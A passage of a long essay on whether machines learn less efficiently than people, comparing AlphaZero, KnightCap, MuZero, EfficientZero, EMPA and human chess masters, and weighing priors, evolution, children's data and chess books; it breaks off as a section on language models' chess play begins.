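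Baxter and colleagues tested two other parts of the head start. When they set every weight to the value of a pawn, so that a queen was worth no more than a pawn, KnightCap started at about 1250 and took more than 1,000 games to reach 1550. Sensible piece values therefore made learning more than five times as fast, in points per game. In the other test, KnightCap started with the usual piece values but played 600 games against itself. This version scored only 11% against the one that had learned online, a gap of roughly 360 points. KnightCap always chose the same move in the same position, so its games against itself were very similar, whereas opponents on the server exposed weaknesses in its play. Its opponents also got stronger as it improved, because most people on the server preferred to play someone of about their own level.

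Self-play can work for this kind of program. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, which started with random weights, learned by playing itself, and then won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Meep also had handcrafted features and a conventional search. AlphaZero had neither handcrafted features nor outside opponents, so it had to learn much of what KnightCap's programmers had built in.

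### One master, six ratios

Comparisons of AlphaZero with a human master give enormously different results depending on the method. The masters in Buenos Aires needed 11,053 hours of practice on average. A player sees a new position every three minutes in a standard game and about every 7.5 seconds in a speed game. If a master sees one every ten seconds in all forms of practice, including reading, that is 360 an hour, or about 4 million in total. This rate is close to that of a speed game, so it favours the machine. At three minutes per position, the total would be only about 220,000.

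We also have to estimate how many positions AlphaZero searched, since Silver and colleagues give the number of games but not their length. At 40 milliseconds a move, a chip that runs one search at a time makes 810,000 moves in nine hours, so all 5,000 chips make about 4 billion. That is 92 moves per game, which is a plausible length if we count both players' moves. Each move took 800 simulations, so the program looked at about 3.2 trillion positions in its searches.

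AlphaZero therefore saw about 1,000 times as many positions on the board as the master did, or about 18,000 times as many if we use the slow pace for the master. If we count the positions AlphaZero searched, we should also count those the master imagined. Assuming the master imagined ten positions for every real one, which is a guess, AlphaZero examined about 70,000 times as many.

| What we count | Human master | AlphaZero | AlphaZero's total divided by the master's |
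|---|---|---|---|
| Hours by the clock | 11,053 | 9 | 1/1,200 |
| Hours of practice, adding up all chips | 11,053 | 45,000 | 4 |
| Energy | 220 kWh | 1,800 kWh | 8 |
| Positions on the board | 4 million | 4 billion | 1,000 |
| Games | 1,700 to 40,000 | 44 million | 1,100 to 26,000 |
| Positions on the board or imagined | 44 million | 3.2 trillion | 70,000 |

The energy figures are based on 20 watts for a brain and 40 watts for a chip, and leave out the training chips, the servers and the cooling. They could easily be off by several times, but the gap in energy is still much smaller than the gap in games.

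The table counts AlphaZero's whole training run, which took it far past master level. Stopping the count when it overtook Stockfish would cut the total by more than half, but AlphaZero was already superhuman by then. KnightCap is closer to the master in strength. If it made about 40 moves a game, it learned from roughly 12,000 of its own positions, less than 1/300 of the number the master saw. However, it examined far more positions in its searches, and its programmers had supplied much of the knowledge that a person gets from practice.

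A chess program may not need any games to learn to play sensibly. KnightCap was rated 1650, slightly above the average tournament player, before it had learned from a single game, because its programmers had built in what they already knew about chess.

### Practising inside a learned model

Newer programs can reduce the number of real games they need by learning a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. They can then try out actions in the model instead of in the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known example, MuZero, also from DeepMind.

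AlphaZero uses the rules of chess throughout its search to work out which position follows each move, while MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules. One part of MuZero's network turns the board into a list of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move, and produces the numbers for the next position. A third part estimates the best moves and the likely winner. The numbers don't need to describe the board in a readable way, as long as they lead to accurate predictions. MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it predicts during its search.

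MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, but its learned model saved few real games, if any. It still played real games, with 800 simulations a move, and trained on about 2 billion positions (a million updates with 2,048 positions each). To learn from fewer real games, a program has to make more use of each one.

Schrittwieser and colleagues showed with Atari video games that a program can learn from much less play. The standard version of MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames, a hundredth as many, or about 39 days of play. It searched its old games again with the latest network, which gave it better targets to learn from without any new play. Its median score across 57 games was 731% of the human score, a little over a third of the standard version's 2,041%.

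The Atari 100k benchmark then set a much tighter limit of 400,000 frames per game, or slightly less than two hours of play, across 26 games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced EfficientZero in 2021, a program built on MuZero that reached a median of 109% of the human score. Among other additions, EfficientZero trained its model to make its prediction of the next state match the state that actually followed. The program could therefore learn something about how the game works from every frame, even when no points were scored.

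*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved this to a median of 129% and a mean of 243%. It also handles the continuous movements of simulated robots. It makes better use of old experience by estimating the value of a situation with its current model, rather than from the rewards that an earlier, weaker version went on to collect.

On this scale, random play scores 0% and the human reference score is 100%. In Frostbite, random play scores 65 points and the human score is 4,335. EfficientZero V2 scored 1,136, so its result is (1,136 − 65) / (4,335 − 65), or about 25%. BBF, another program in the same comparison, scored about 54% in two hours by using a larger network and learning more from each frame. An earlier DeepMind program got less than a tenth of a professional gamer's score in Frostbite after 924 hours.

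The average hides large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and in Asterix it scored more than seven times as much as the human. But in Private Eye it scored 100 points against the human 69,571, and in Freeway it scored nothing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that programs tend to do badly when rewards are rare or when they have to explore a large space systematically. They do best in fast games that give points constantly. So after two hours of play, the same program can look more or less efficient than a person depending on which game we choose.

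MuZero and EfficientZero mainly use their models to predict what would follow from the current situation, whereas the Dreamer programs use theirs to practise on whole sequences of predicted events. According to the same essay, DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. The task takes thousands of decisions and offers few rewards along the way. Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that simulator. It still learned most of the simulator when only 100 of those hours included a record of the keys and mouse movements. That is impressive, but 2,500 hours is a lot of video, and all of it shows people who already know how to play.

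### Do imagined games count?

If a program can practise in its own model, we have to decide whether that practice counts as experience. Byrnes thinks it does when we compare machines with people. He imagines someone arguing that AlphaZero needed only 100 games to learn the rules, and could just as well have played the other 39,999,900 in its own model. He would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how such systems work.

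Byrnes also argues that mental practice takes up time people could have spent on new experience, because they are not paying attention to anything else while they replay a chess game in their heads. A machine can do imagined practice in addition to its real experience, and with a fast enough computer, it can do any amount. Byrnes therefore thinks EfficientZero's methods are useful for engineers with limited data but somewhat irrelevant to a comparison with people.

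One reply is that people also rehearse in their heads, and nobody counts that practice. The brain replays past experience, and much of this may happen without our noticing, including during sleep. A commenter on the essay suggested that these unconscious simulations might run many times faster than real life. Byrnes did not find this plausible, but didn't explain why in that discussion.

To match the 4 billion positions that AlphaZero saw on the board, a master would have to rehearse about 100 positions a second throughout those 11,053 hours, or about six a second, day and night, for the first 20 years of life. People very likely do some unconscious rehearsal, but it would be surprising if they rehearsed chess at that speed for their whole childhood. Rehearsal could explain part of the gap with AlphaZero, although AlphaZero also became much stronger than a master.

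A stricter count, which includes only games that brought in outside information, gives the opposite result. AlphaZero knew the rules from the beginning and trained only by playing itself, so everything it learned about chess follows from those rules. By this count, it learned chess from zero games, while a human master needed thousands of games and many books.

Zero and 44 million are both correct counts of the games the program needed. Zero measures how much evidence about the world it needed, and 44 million measures how much work it took to turn the rules into skill. The argument from chess compares one learner's practice with another's, so Byrnes is right that the 44 million games count. But they are a poor measure of how much data a machine needs to find out how the world works, because a program can't generate facts about the world by playing against itself.

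A learned model also can't supply facts missing from the games it learned from. Suppose a program has to learn the rules of chess from a small number of games, and none of them includes *en passant*, a rare way for one pawn to capture another. It could practise for millions of imagined games without meeting the move. Imagined games help the program use what it already knows, but someone still has to play real games that contain the missing facts.

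### Nobody was saving games

Chess programs may also use so many games because their designers had no reason to use fewer. Self-play needs only computing time, and a company with 5,000 spare chips can generate millions of games within a day. It makes sense to use that many if doing so makes training simpler or faster.

AlphaZero's figures fit this explanation. Its 700,000 updates used 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion in total, while its games contained about 4 billion by the estimate above. At least a quarter of the positions were therefore never used for training. The real share must have been higher, because the program picked positions at random and would have picked some more than once. A person who had to spend time playing every game would have gone over each one several times.

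The Atari 100k benchmark shows what programs can achieve when researchers design them to learn from less experience. After the same two hours of play, MuZero's median score was 23% of the human score, EfficientZero's was 109% and EfficientZero V2's was 129%. Chess doesn't seem to have a similar benchmark that limits the number of games, so nobody knows how few a program like AlphaZero would need. The number is probably a lot smaller than 44 million, but there's no good reason to assume it would be as small as a person's. Even the Atari programs designed to learn from little experience still score below humans in many games.

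Easy access to practice also can't explain why AI learns slowly where practice is hard to get. Byrnes gives the example of driving. He argues that if a general learning algorithm could take in the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience from simulations, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, companies would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author replied that the computers in cars are too small for such a system. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, so even if he is right, the machine would need several hundred times as much driving practice as a teenager.

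## What a learner knows before the first game

Premise 3, that the comparison puts people and machines on equal terms, is weakest when it comes to what each starts with. AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and random parameters, while a person playing a first game has already spent years among objects, rivals and other games. Researchers call whatever a learner brings to a task a prior, whether it comes from genes, earlier learning or a designer.

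Adult novices already know a good deal that applies to chess. They know that a piece stays where it is until somebody moves it, what straight lines, diagonals and corners are, and how to take turns. They also expect an opponent to want something and to get in their way. They have learned from other games what it means to capture, win or draw, and somebody can explain the rest in a language they already speak.

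Some of this knowledge, which Lake and colleagues call "start-up software", appears very early in life. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals. A child watching an expert play a video game can therefore guess that the character is seeking some objects and avoiding others, and so learn which are good without touching any.

The board-game experiments by Collins and colleagues show how well such general knowledge explains people's judgements of who will win a game. Their Intuitive Gamer models a novice who looks only one move ahead. When it simulated about six games before predicting who would win, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgements, about as much as the noise in those judgements allowed. The model of expert play accounted for only 65%, although it examined about 500 times as many positions.

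Games also suit people because people design them. *VideoGameBench* (2025) notes that designers make video games easy to pick up by relying on assumptions players already have. Chess is a human invention too, with two armies, a king to protect and an enemy to trap.

### Twenty minutes of Frostbite

In Frostbite, the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo, avoids birds, bears and cold water, and has to get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's early program started with almost no knowledge of any of this, and after 924 hours it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer. Lake and colleagues also report that an improved version scored below 3.5% of the professional's score after two hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. Random play gets about 1.5%.

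Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and tried the game. The professional averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after no more than twenty. The test was informal, both players had a stake in the result, and single scores vary a lot. But 924 hours is almost 2,800 times as long as twenty minutes, and luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

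Lake and colleagues think people quickly form a rough theory of the game and use it to plan. The program got points for each floe it landed on, which guided it towards the igloo, whereas people can work out what the igloo is for without the points. People can also switch goals immediately. If asked to get the lowest possible score or to beat a friend by only a little, they would know roughly what to do, while the program would need retraining.

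A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that the person and the program were not really doing the same task, since the person has years of experience with similar problems and the program starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines should not have to either. That is a good reply for researchers who want to build better machines, but it doesn't help the argument from chess, because it means that some of people's apparent speed comes from what they had already learned.

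### A platform game without its clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know by changing a game so that this knowledge no longer helped. In the original game, a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and angry pink creatures, takes a key and opens a door. The researchers then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same layout and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

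| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders looked normal but needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and useful things looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
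| Textures filled the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues disappeared together | 20 | 40 |

Players also took about three minutes when the researchers reversed the arrow keys or turned the game on its side so that things fell sideways.

Knowing what a key is for helped players, but two more general assumptions helped more. Players assume that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. These assumptions also appear earlier in infancy. Infants have a basic notion of objects at about two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months.

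In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates how long people need, because those who quit would presumably have taken longer.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the meaning of the objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. Only the version in which similar things looked different slowed it down, and there it needed nearly twice as many actions. Its network uses the same pattern detectors on every part of the screen, so even this program had a useful prior, in effect an assumption that things that look alike are alike.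 The figures are averages of five successful training runs and leave out any that failed.

People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when the textures were unfamiliar. The program needed about 4 million either way, so changing the textures alone reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

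### A program that expects objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a program called EMPA some of the assumptions that people have. EMPA assumes that a game contains several kinds of objects, that some of them move, chase or flee, and that something happens only when two objects touch. It also assumes that the game ends when some kind of object runs out, for example when no butterflies are left.

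Within these assumptions there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games with ten kinds of objects. EMPA has to find out which one it is playing. It scores each candidate description of the game, θ, with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(θ).

A description scores well if it predicted what happened and was plausible to begin with. EMPA treats all descriptions as equally plausible at first, so its head start is having the right list of candidates. The list has 3.6 × 10^37 entries, but picking one takes only about 125 yes-or-no answers (the base-2 logarithm), and a single collision can rule out a large share of them. EMPA therefore seeks out kinds of objects it hasn't touched yet. It then uses the best description to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead.

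The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Each person played six, and 20 people played each game. Every object appeared as a block of one colour, with the colours shuffled between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The measure of learning efficiency was

(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken).

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. One who wins four of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.8 × 4/100,000 = 0.000032, about 300 times less. The results in the game Zelda were close to this. People and EMPA won every level within 500 steps, while DDQN, an improved version of the program that struggled with Frostbite, won four in 100,000 steps and never reached the fifth.

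EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's in about two thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22 of those.

This is strong evidence that good assumptions can make a machine learn a simple game as fast as a person does. But EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people had to find them on a screen. Its candidate descriptions were also in the same language the designers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work when its assumptions fit less well. DDQN was also a weak comparison, because it explored at random for its first 1,000 actions, and people had usually finished by then.

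In the discussion under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one commenter cited EMPA as support for the essay. Another objected that EMPA is not a deep learning system and so is not evidence about deep learning. The reply was that EMPA shows how much of people's speed comes from their priors. It does, at least for simple games, but it doesn't show how much experience a neural network would need to acquire such priors by itself.

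### Three hours of lessons after 117,000 hours of life

The problem with premise 3 is clearer if we separate total sample efficiency, which counts all of a learner's experience, from marginal sample efficiency, which counts only the experience added for the new skill. The two are the same for AlphaZero, since it had no experience before its 44 million games. But a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours by the age of 20. If that person learns to play sensible chess in three hours, their marginal experience is three hours and their total experience is about 117,003.

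The argument from chess compares the additional experience a person needs to learn the game with the total experience a machine needs. KnightCap similarly looked like a fast learner because the count of its 308 games left out the knowledge its programmers had built in.

Whether a trained language model looks like an efficient learner can depend on whether its training text is counted. That text is far more than any person could read, but the essay notes that such a model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the documentation once. The essay compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" while somebody points at a striped, horse-like animal. The child has already learned to recognise animals and only needs to attach a name.

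This is compatible with Patel's point that training each new skill into a model takes a lot of extra data. A model may learn a notation from one example in its input and still need thousands of practice tasks before it handles legal contracts reliably.

### Did evolution do the training?

If we count experience before the first game, it isn't obvious why we should start counting at birth. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Squirrels a few months old can leap between trees, colts walk on the day they are born, and spiders can hunt without practice. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

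Zador describes learning as two loops. Within its lifetime, an animal learns from experience. Across generations, over quadrillions of lives, evolution has selected the brain wiring that leads to more offspring. This wiring is already well organised at birth, so the animal can learn quickly. An artificial network's training has to cover both loops. If this is right, a comparison that starts at birth leaves out most of the human's training.

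Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of so much training. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome is actually about 750 megabytes, because it has about 3 billion letters and each is one of four, which takes two bits to store.

Zador's own calculation supports Patel on this point. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so specifying all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, roughly 1/600,000 of that.

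Patel concludes that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define the errors that learning reduces. The learning then takes place during a person's life. Zador agrees that the genome cannot list the brain's connections, and argues that it contains rules for making them. A rule can be much shorter than the network it produces. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size.

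Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can encode a skill. Their artificial genome was a small network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and returns the strength of the connection between them. They trained the larger network on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the larger network from the small one, and repeated these steps. In the video game BeamRider, they compressed a network with 3.3 million parameters about 3,500-fold, to fewer than a thousand. The rebuilt network played almost as well in its first game as a fully trained one.

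This weakens Patel's argument, because a small genome can hold more skill than its size suggests. But the 3,500-fold compression is still about 170 times less than a brain would need, and a brain can do much more than play one video game. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the same idea to two other small tasks, and its heavily compressed networks again did as well as directly trained ones.

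People can't have evolved a knowledge of chess, which is only about 1,500 years old. Evolution could help a chess player only by making people better at learning, and the evidence from artificial networks on this is mixed. In an image-recognition task, Shuvaev and colleagues found that networks built from their artificial genome started at a higher level than random ones but improved no faster. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), simulated evolution produced networks that were no better at first but learned about ten times as fast. Both experiments used small networks, and neither closely simulated real evolution.

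The genome could also help by supplying reward signals. Adam Marblestone, whom Patel interviewed, suggests that inborn drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity make people learn more from the same experience. Programs used to fail at Atari games in which points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge. When designers added a reward for reaching new situations, a form of curiosity, the program Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. Such a reward takes very little information to specify, so it would easily fit in a genome. Byrnes doubts that inborn rewards explain much of the gap.

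The chess comparison is fairer if Patel is right than if Zador is. If evolution mainly found good settings and rewards, its counterpart for AlphaZero is the researchers' work in designing the program. Comparing AlphaZero's 44 million games with a player's 11,000 hours leaves out both.

### How much data does a child get?

Another possibility is that children receive far more data than we assume. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in over a petabyte through the eyes, about 57 times the amount of text used to train a large language model. The appendix to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that he overestimated how much information the optic nerve carries. *The restless brain*, an article on brain activity, gives even lower figures for how much information gets past the eye.

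The table applies these rates to a 12-year-old, who has been awake for about 200 million seconds. It compares the totals with 40 trillion tokens of text, or about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, assuming four bits per token.

| Where we measure the visual data | Bits per second | Total by age 12, compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10 billion | 12,500 times as much |
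| Leaving the eyes (LeCun) | 160 million | 200 times as much |
| Leaving the eyes (the essay's correction) | 12 million | 15 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 1.25 times as much |
| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 1/80 as much |

The answer depends almost entirely on where we measure. Leading models also train on images, which the table leaves out.

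Evidence from blind and deaf people suggests that the amount of sensory data matters less than the table might imply. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. Yet people who are blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are basically as capable as anyone else, except where a task depends on the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people. Neither cites studies, but the general point is hardly in dispute. This is a good argument against explaining human intelligence by the volume of sights and sounds, but not against priors in general, since blind people also handle objects, find their way around and deal with people who want things.

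Exposure to language is easier to count. Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that a child hears up to a million words a month, or about 60 million by the age of five. Children who hear little language get about a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads a lot may have taken in 400 million words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, about 1,250 times as many as the well-read adult and 80,000 times as many as the five-year-old who heard least. That child can still learn a new board game at school, but Frank reported that language models trained on a child's amount of text could at best produce incoherent continuations.

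Frank suggests three explanations for why people need less language than models do, and all three could be true. Children may be born with some knowledge of objects and people, or with brains that pick it up quickly. They connect words to what they see and touch. And adults talk with them, often in simplified language, while a model reads text written for other readers. Frank also warns that children usually get simple tests with plenty of support, while models get complicated ones. But he expects a gap to remain even with matched tests, since adults pass most of the models' tests after reading and hearing far less language than the models were trained on.

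### What priors leave unexplained

For simple games, priors probably explain most of the gap. In the platform game, removing the visual clues slowed people about 11-fold, while the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the smaller game. If the slowdown were the same in both games, people without those clues would still be about 120 times as efficient as the program. But players in the hardest version still knew that things fall and that games have goals, so the full effect of priors must be larger. EMPA closed nearly all of the gap once it had suitable assumptions. Better learning methods also help. EfficientZero V2 got about a quarter of the human score in Frostbite after two hours, with no prior knowledge of igloos.

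Prior knowledge explains much less about mastering chess. Spikes suggest danger, but a bishop's shape doesn't suggest that it moves diagonally. Knowing about objects, space and rivals lets a novice play sensibly in the first game, but it doesn't include the tens of thousands of patterns that a master learns over 11,000 hours. AlphaZero saw about 1,000 times as many positions on the board as a master did, and a novice's general knowledge probably accounts for only a small part of that difference. We can't attribute the rest to slow learning either, because AlphaZero became far stronger than any master and had no reason to play fewer games.

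Premise 3 is therefore false as stated, but correcting it doesn't eliminate the human advantage. A fairer test would give a chess program everything a novice knows except chess, then count how many games it needed to become a master.

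## What chess books supply

In the argument from chess, "a few books" count as a small amount of experience. Someone can read them in a few weeks, but other people took far longer to work out what is in them. A good chess writer has typically played thousands of games and studied many more by earlier players, and gives the reader mostly the conclusions. Readers therefore draw on more experience than their own games.

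### One rule about a king and a pawn

Some chess games come down to a king and a pawn against a lone king. If the pawn reaches the far end of the board, it becomes a queen and the stronger side wins easily. Otherwise, the game is a draw. Beginners' books on the endgame give a rule for one important case. When the pawn is on the fifth row, counting from its own side, and its king stands directly in front of it on the sixth, the stronger side can always win, no matter whose turn it is. The exception is a pawn on the left or right edge, where the defender can draw by getting into the corner.

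The pawn can be on any of six files (columns), leaving out the two at the edges. The other king can be on any of 55 squares, because the stronger king occupies or guards nine of the 64. Either side may be next to move. The rule therefore settles 6 × 55 × 2 = 660 positions, and it takes about a minute to learn.

If one game in 50 reaches an ending of this kind, which is a guess and probably a generous one, a learner trying to find this rule from the results of games would see ten examples in 500 games. If the pawn is equally likely to be on any file, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten has an edge pawn. But beginners often spoil winning positions, so a single draw with an edge pawn would look like another mistake. After 1,500 games, the learner would have seen 30 examples, seven or eight of them with edge pawns, and the pattern might start to show. At the same rate, the German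 late starters would have seen three or four examples in ten years of tournament play.

A sensible player would set the position up on a board and try it out rather than wait for it to come up in a game. A computer that knows the rules of chess can work out the result of every arrangement of two kings and a pawn by going backwards from the wins, without playing any games. There are fewer than 400,000 of these arrangements, counting whose turn it is. In an ending this small, the book saves a program almost no work. It saves much more in positions with many pieces, where nobody can calculate everything and players have to rely on what worked before.

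### Eight players, two lives each

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) measured how far written advice can replace a learner's own experience. Eighty people, in ten chains of eight, played ten simple video games in which coloured blocks stood for the objects. Nobody explained the rules. Each player had only two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player in the chain, who read it, played, and could revise it before passing it on.

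The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later player in a chain completed about 1.5 more levels on average than the one before and needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six.

The researchers then compared the chains with people from the study that introduced the program EMPA, who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, a chain and a lone player reached the same highest level after roughly the same number of lives, so the messages did not clearly reduce the total number of lives it took to master a game. They let the eighth player start where the seventh had stopped, and that player used only two of the chain's total of up to 16 lives per game.

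The comparison slightly disadvantages the chains, because each new player had to start again from the first level, while lone players continued from the level they had reached. The totals may therefore understate how much the messages helped. Still, the chains are a good illustration of how a chess book lets its reader learn from few games, because other people have already played the rest.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, tested the effect of a single message from a previous player, using similar games and 120 people. People who learned alone typically needed four attempts, and those who had read a message needed 2.25. Advice helped most when the rules were hard to guess or the dangers were easy to describe, and least in fast games that depended on reactions. About one message in nine contained a mistake, and these mistakes could mislead players. One player,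 wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average.

Colas and colleagues also built a program that learns from advice. It extends EMPA's method of scoring candidate descriptions of a game, θ, by adding a term for the message:

p(θ | what happened, message) ∝ p(what happened | θ) × p(message | θ) × p(θ).

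Suppose the program assigns equal probability to yellow blocks being deadly and being harmless. A player who believes they are deadly might write "avoid yellow" 30% of the time, while one who believes they are harmless might write it 1% of the time. After reading that advice, the program would rate the blocks 30 times as likely to be deadly as harmless. Without the advice, it might have to lose a life to find out. The program typically needed 2.5 attempts without advice and 1.25 with it.

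The program used a language model, Llama 3.1, to estimate how likely a player was to write each message. When Llama 3.1 played the games by itself, advice did not reliably improve its results, and it solved the first level in only three of the ten games. The model dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a system can understand language well enough to interpret advice for another program and still fail to act on that advice itself.

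### Four world champions study AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and still found much of what chess books contain. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be detected in its network's internal activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people did not, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

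Researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activation that were consistently stronger along the line of play it chose than along lines it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, then discarded those that matched human games better than AlphaZero's own and those they could not teach to a weaker version of the program.

The weaker version came from an earlier stage of AlphaZero's training and chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions for that concept. The researchers trained it on a small set of example positions and tested it on new ones. Reaching the same level through self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training. AlphaZero's original run used about 63 games per update, so if the rounds were of similar size, the examples replaced roughly 600,000 to 16 million games.

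That is a large reduction, but it applies to one type of position at a time, while AlphaZero's games also improved the rest of its play. The test also eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, so the range describes a small and unusually teachable group. Random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's own moves as the answers, helped the student much less, which suggests that choosing good examples is a large part of what a teacher provides.

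Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the same kind of lesson. Each tried to find the best move in 12 to 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying | Puzzles solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
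| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. There was no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a proof of concept.

The lesson contained no explanations, only positions and moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the other side's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later. A beginner who saw the same dozen puzzles would presumably learn nothing from them. The grandmasters learned from so few examples because they had spent decades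 learning the patterns needed to understand them. Chess books also convey experience most effectively to readers who already have a lot of it.

### Programs that read the manual

Programs learned to use game manuals well before language models could hold a conversation. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) describes a system that S. R. K. Branavan and colleagues first presented in 2011. It played the strategy game Civilization II using the 2,083-sentence official manual. Before each move, the program simulated 500 continuations of the game, learning as it did so which sentences were relevant to the current situation and which moves they supported. It won more often than a version without the manual, but it still had to learn by trial and error what the sentences meant for play.

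Later systems had the same weakness. Colas and colleagues describe programs that combine reinforcement learning with written instructions, and that need thousands of rounds of play paired with text before they can use the text. These programs cannot understand a new kind of message they see only once. They had to learn to read from the game itself, whereas a person who opens a chess book can already read.

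*Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (2023) took 1,164 sentences about 91 games from a chess textbook and labelled each relevant sentence by whether it described a move favourably. It then trained language models to make the same judgement. The best one scored 68% on a measure that combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Such a model is useful for turning a book into training data, but recognising that an author likes a move is very different from finding a good move in a new position.

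### How well language models play chess

Language models can read any chess book, and the leading ones have probably read many. It has been surprisingly hard to establish how well they play.

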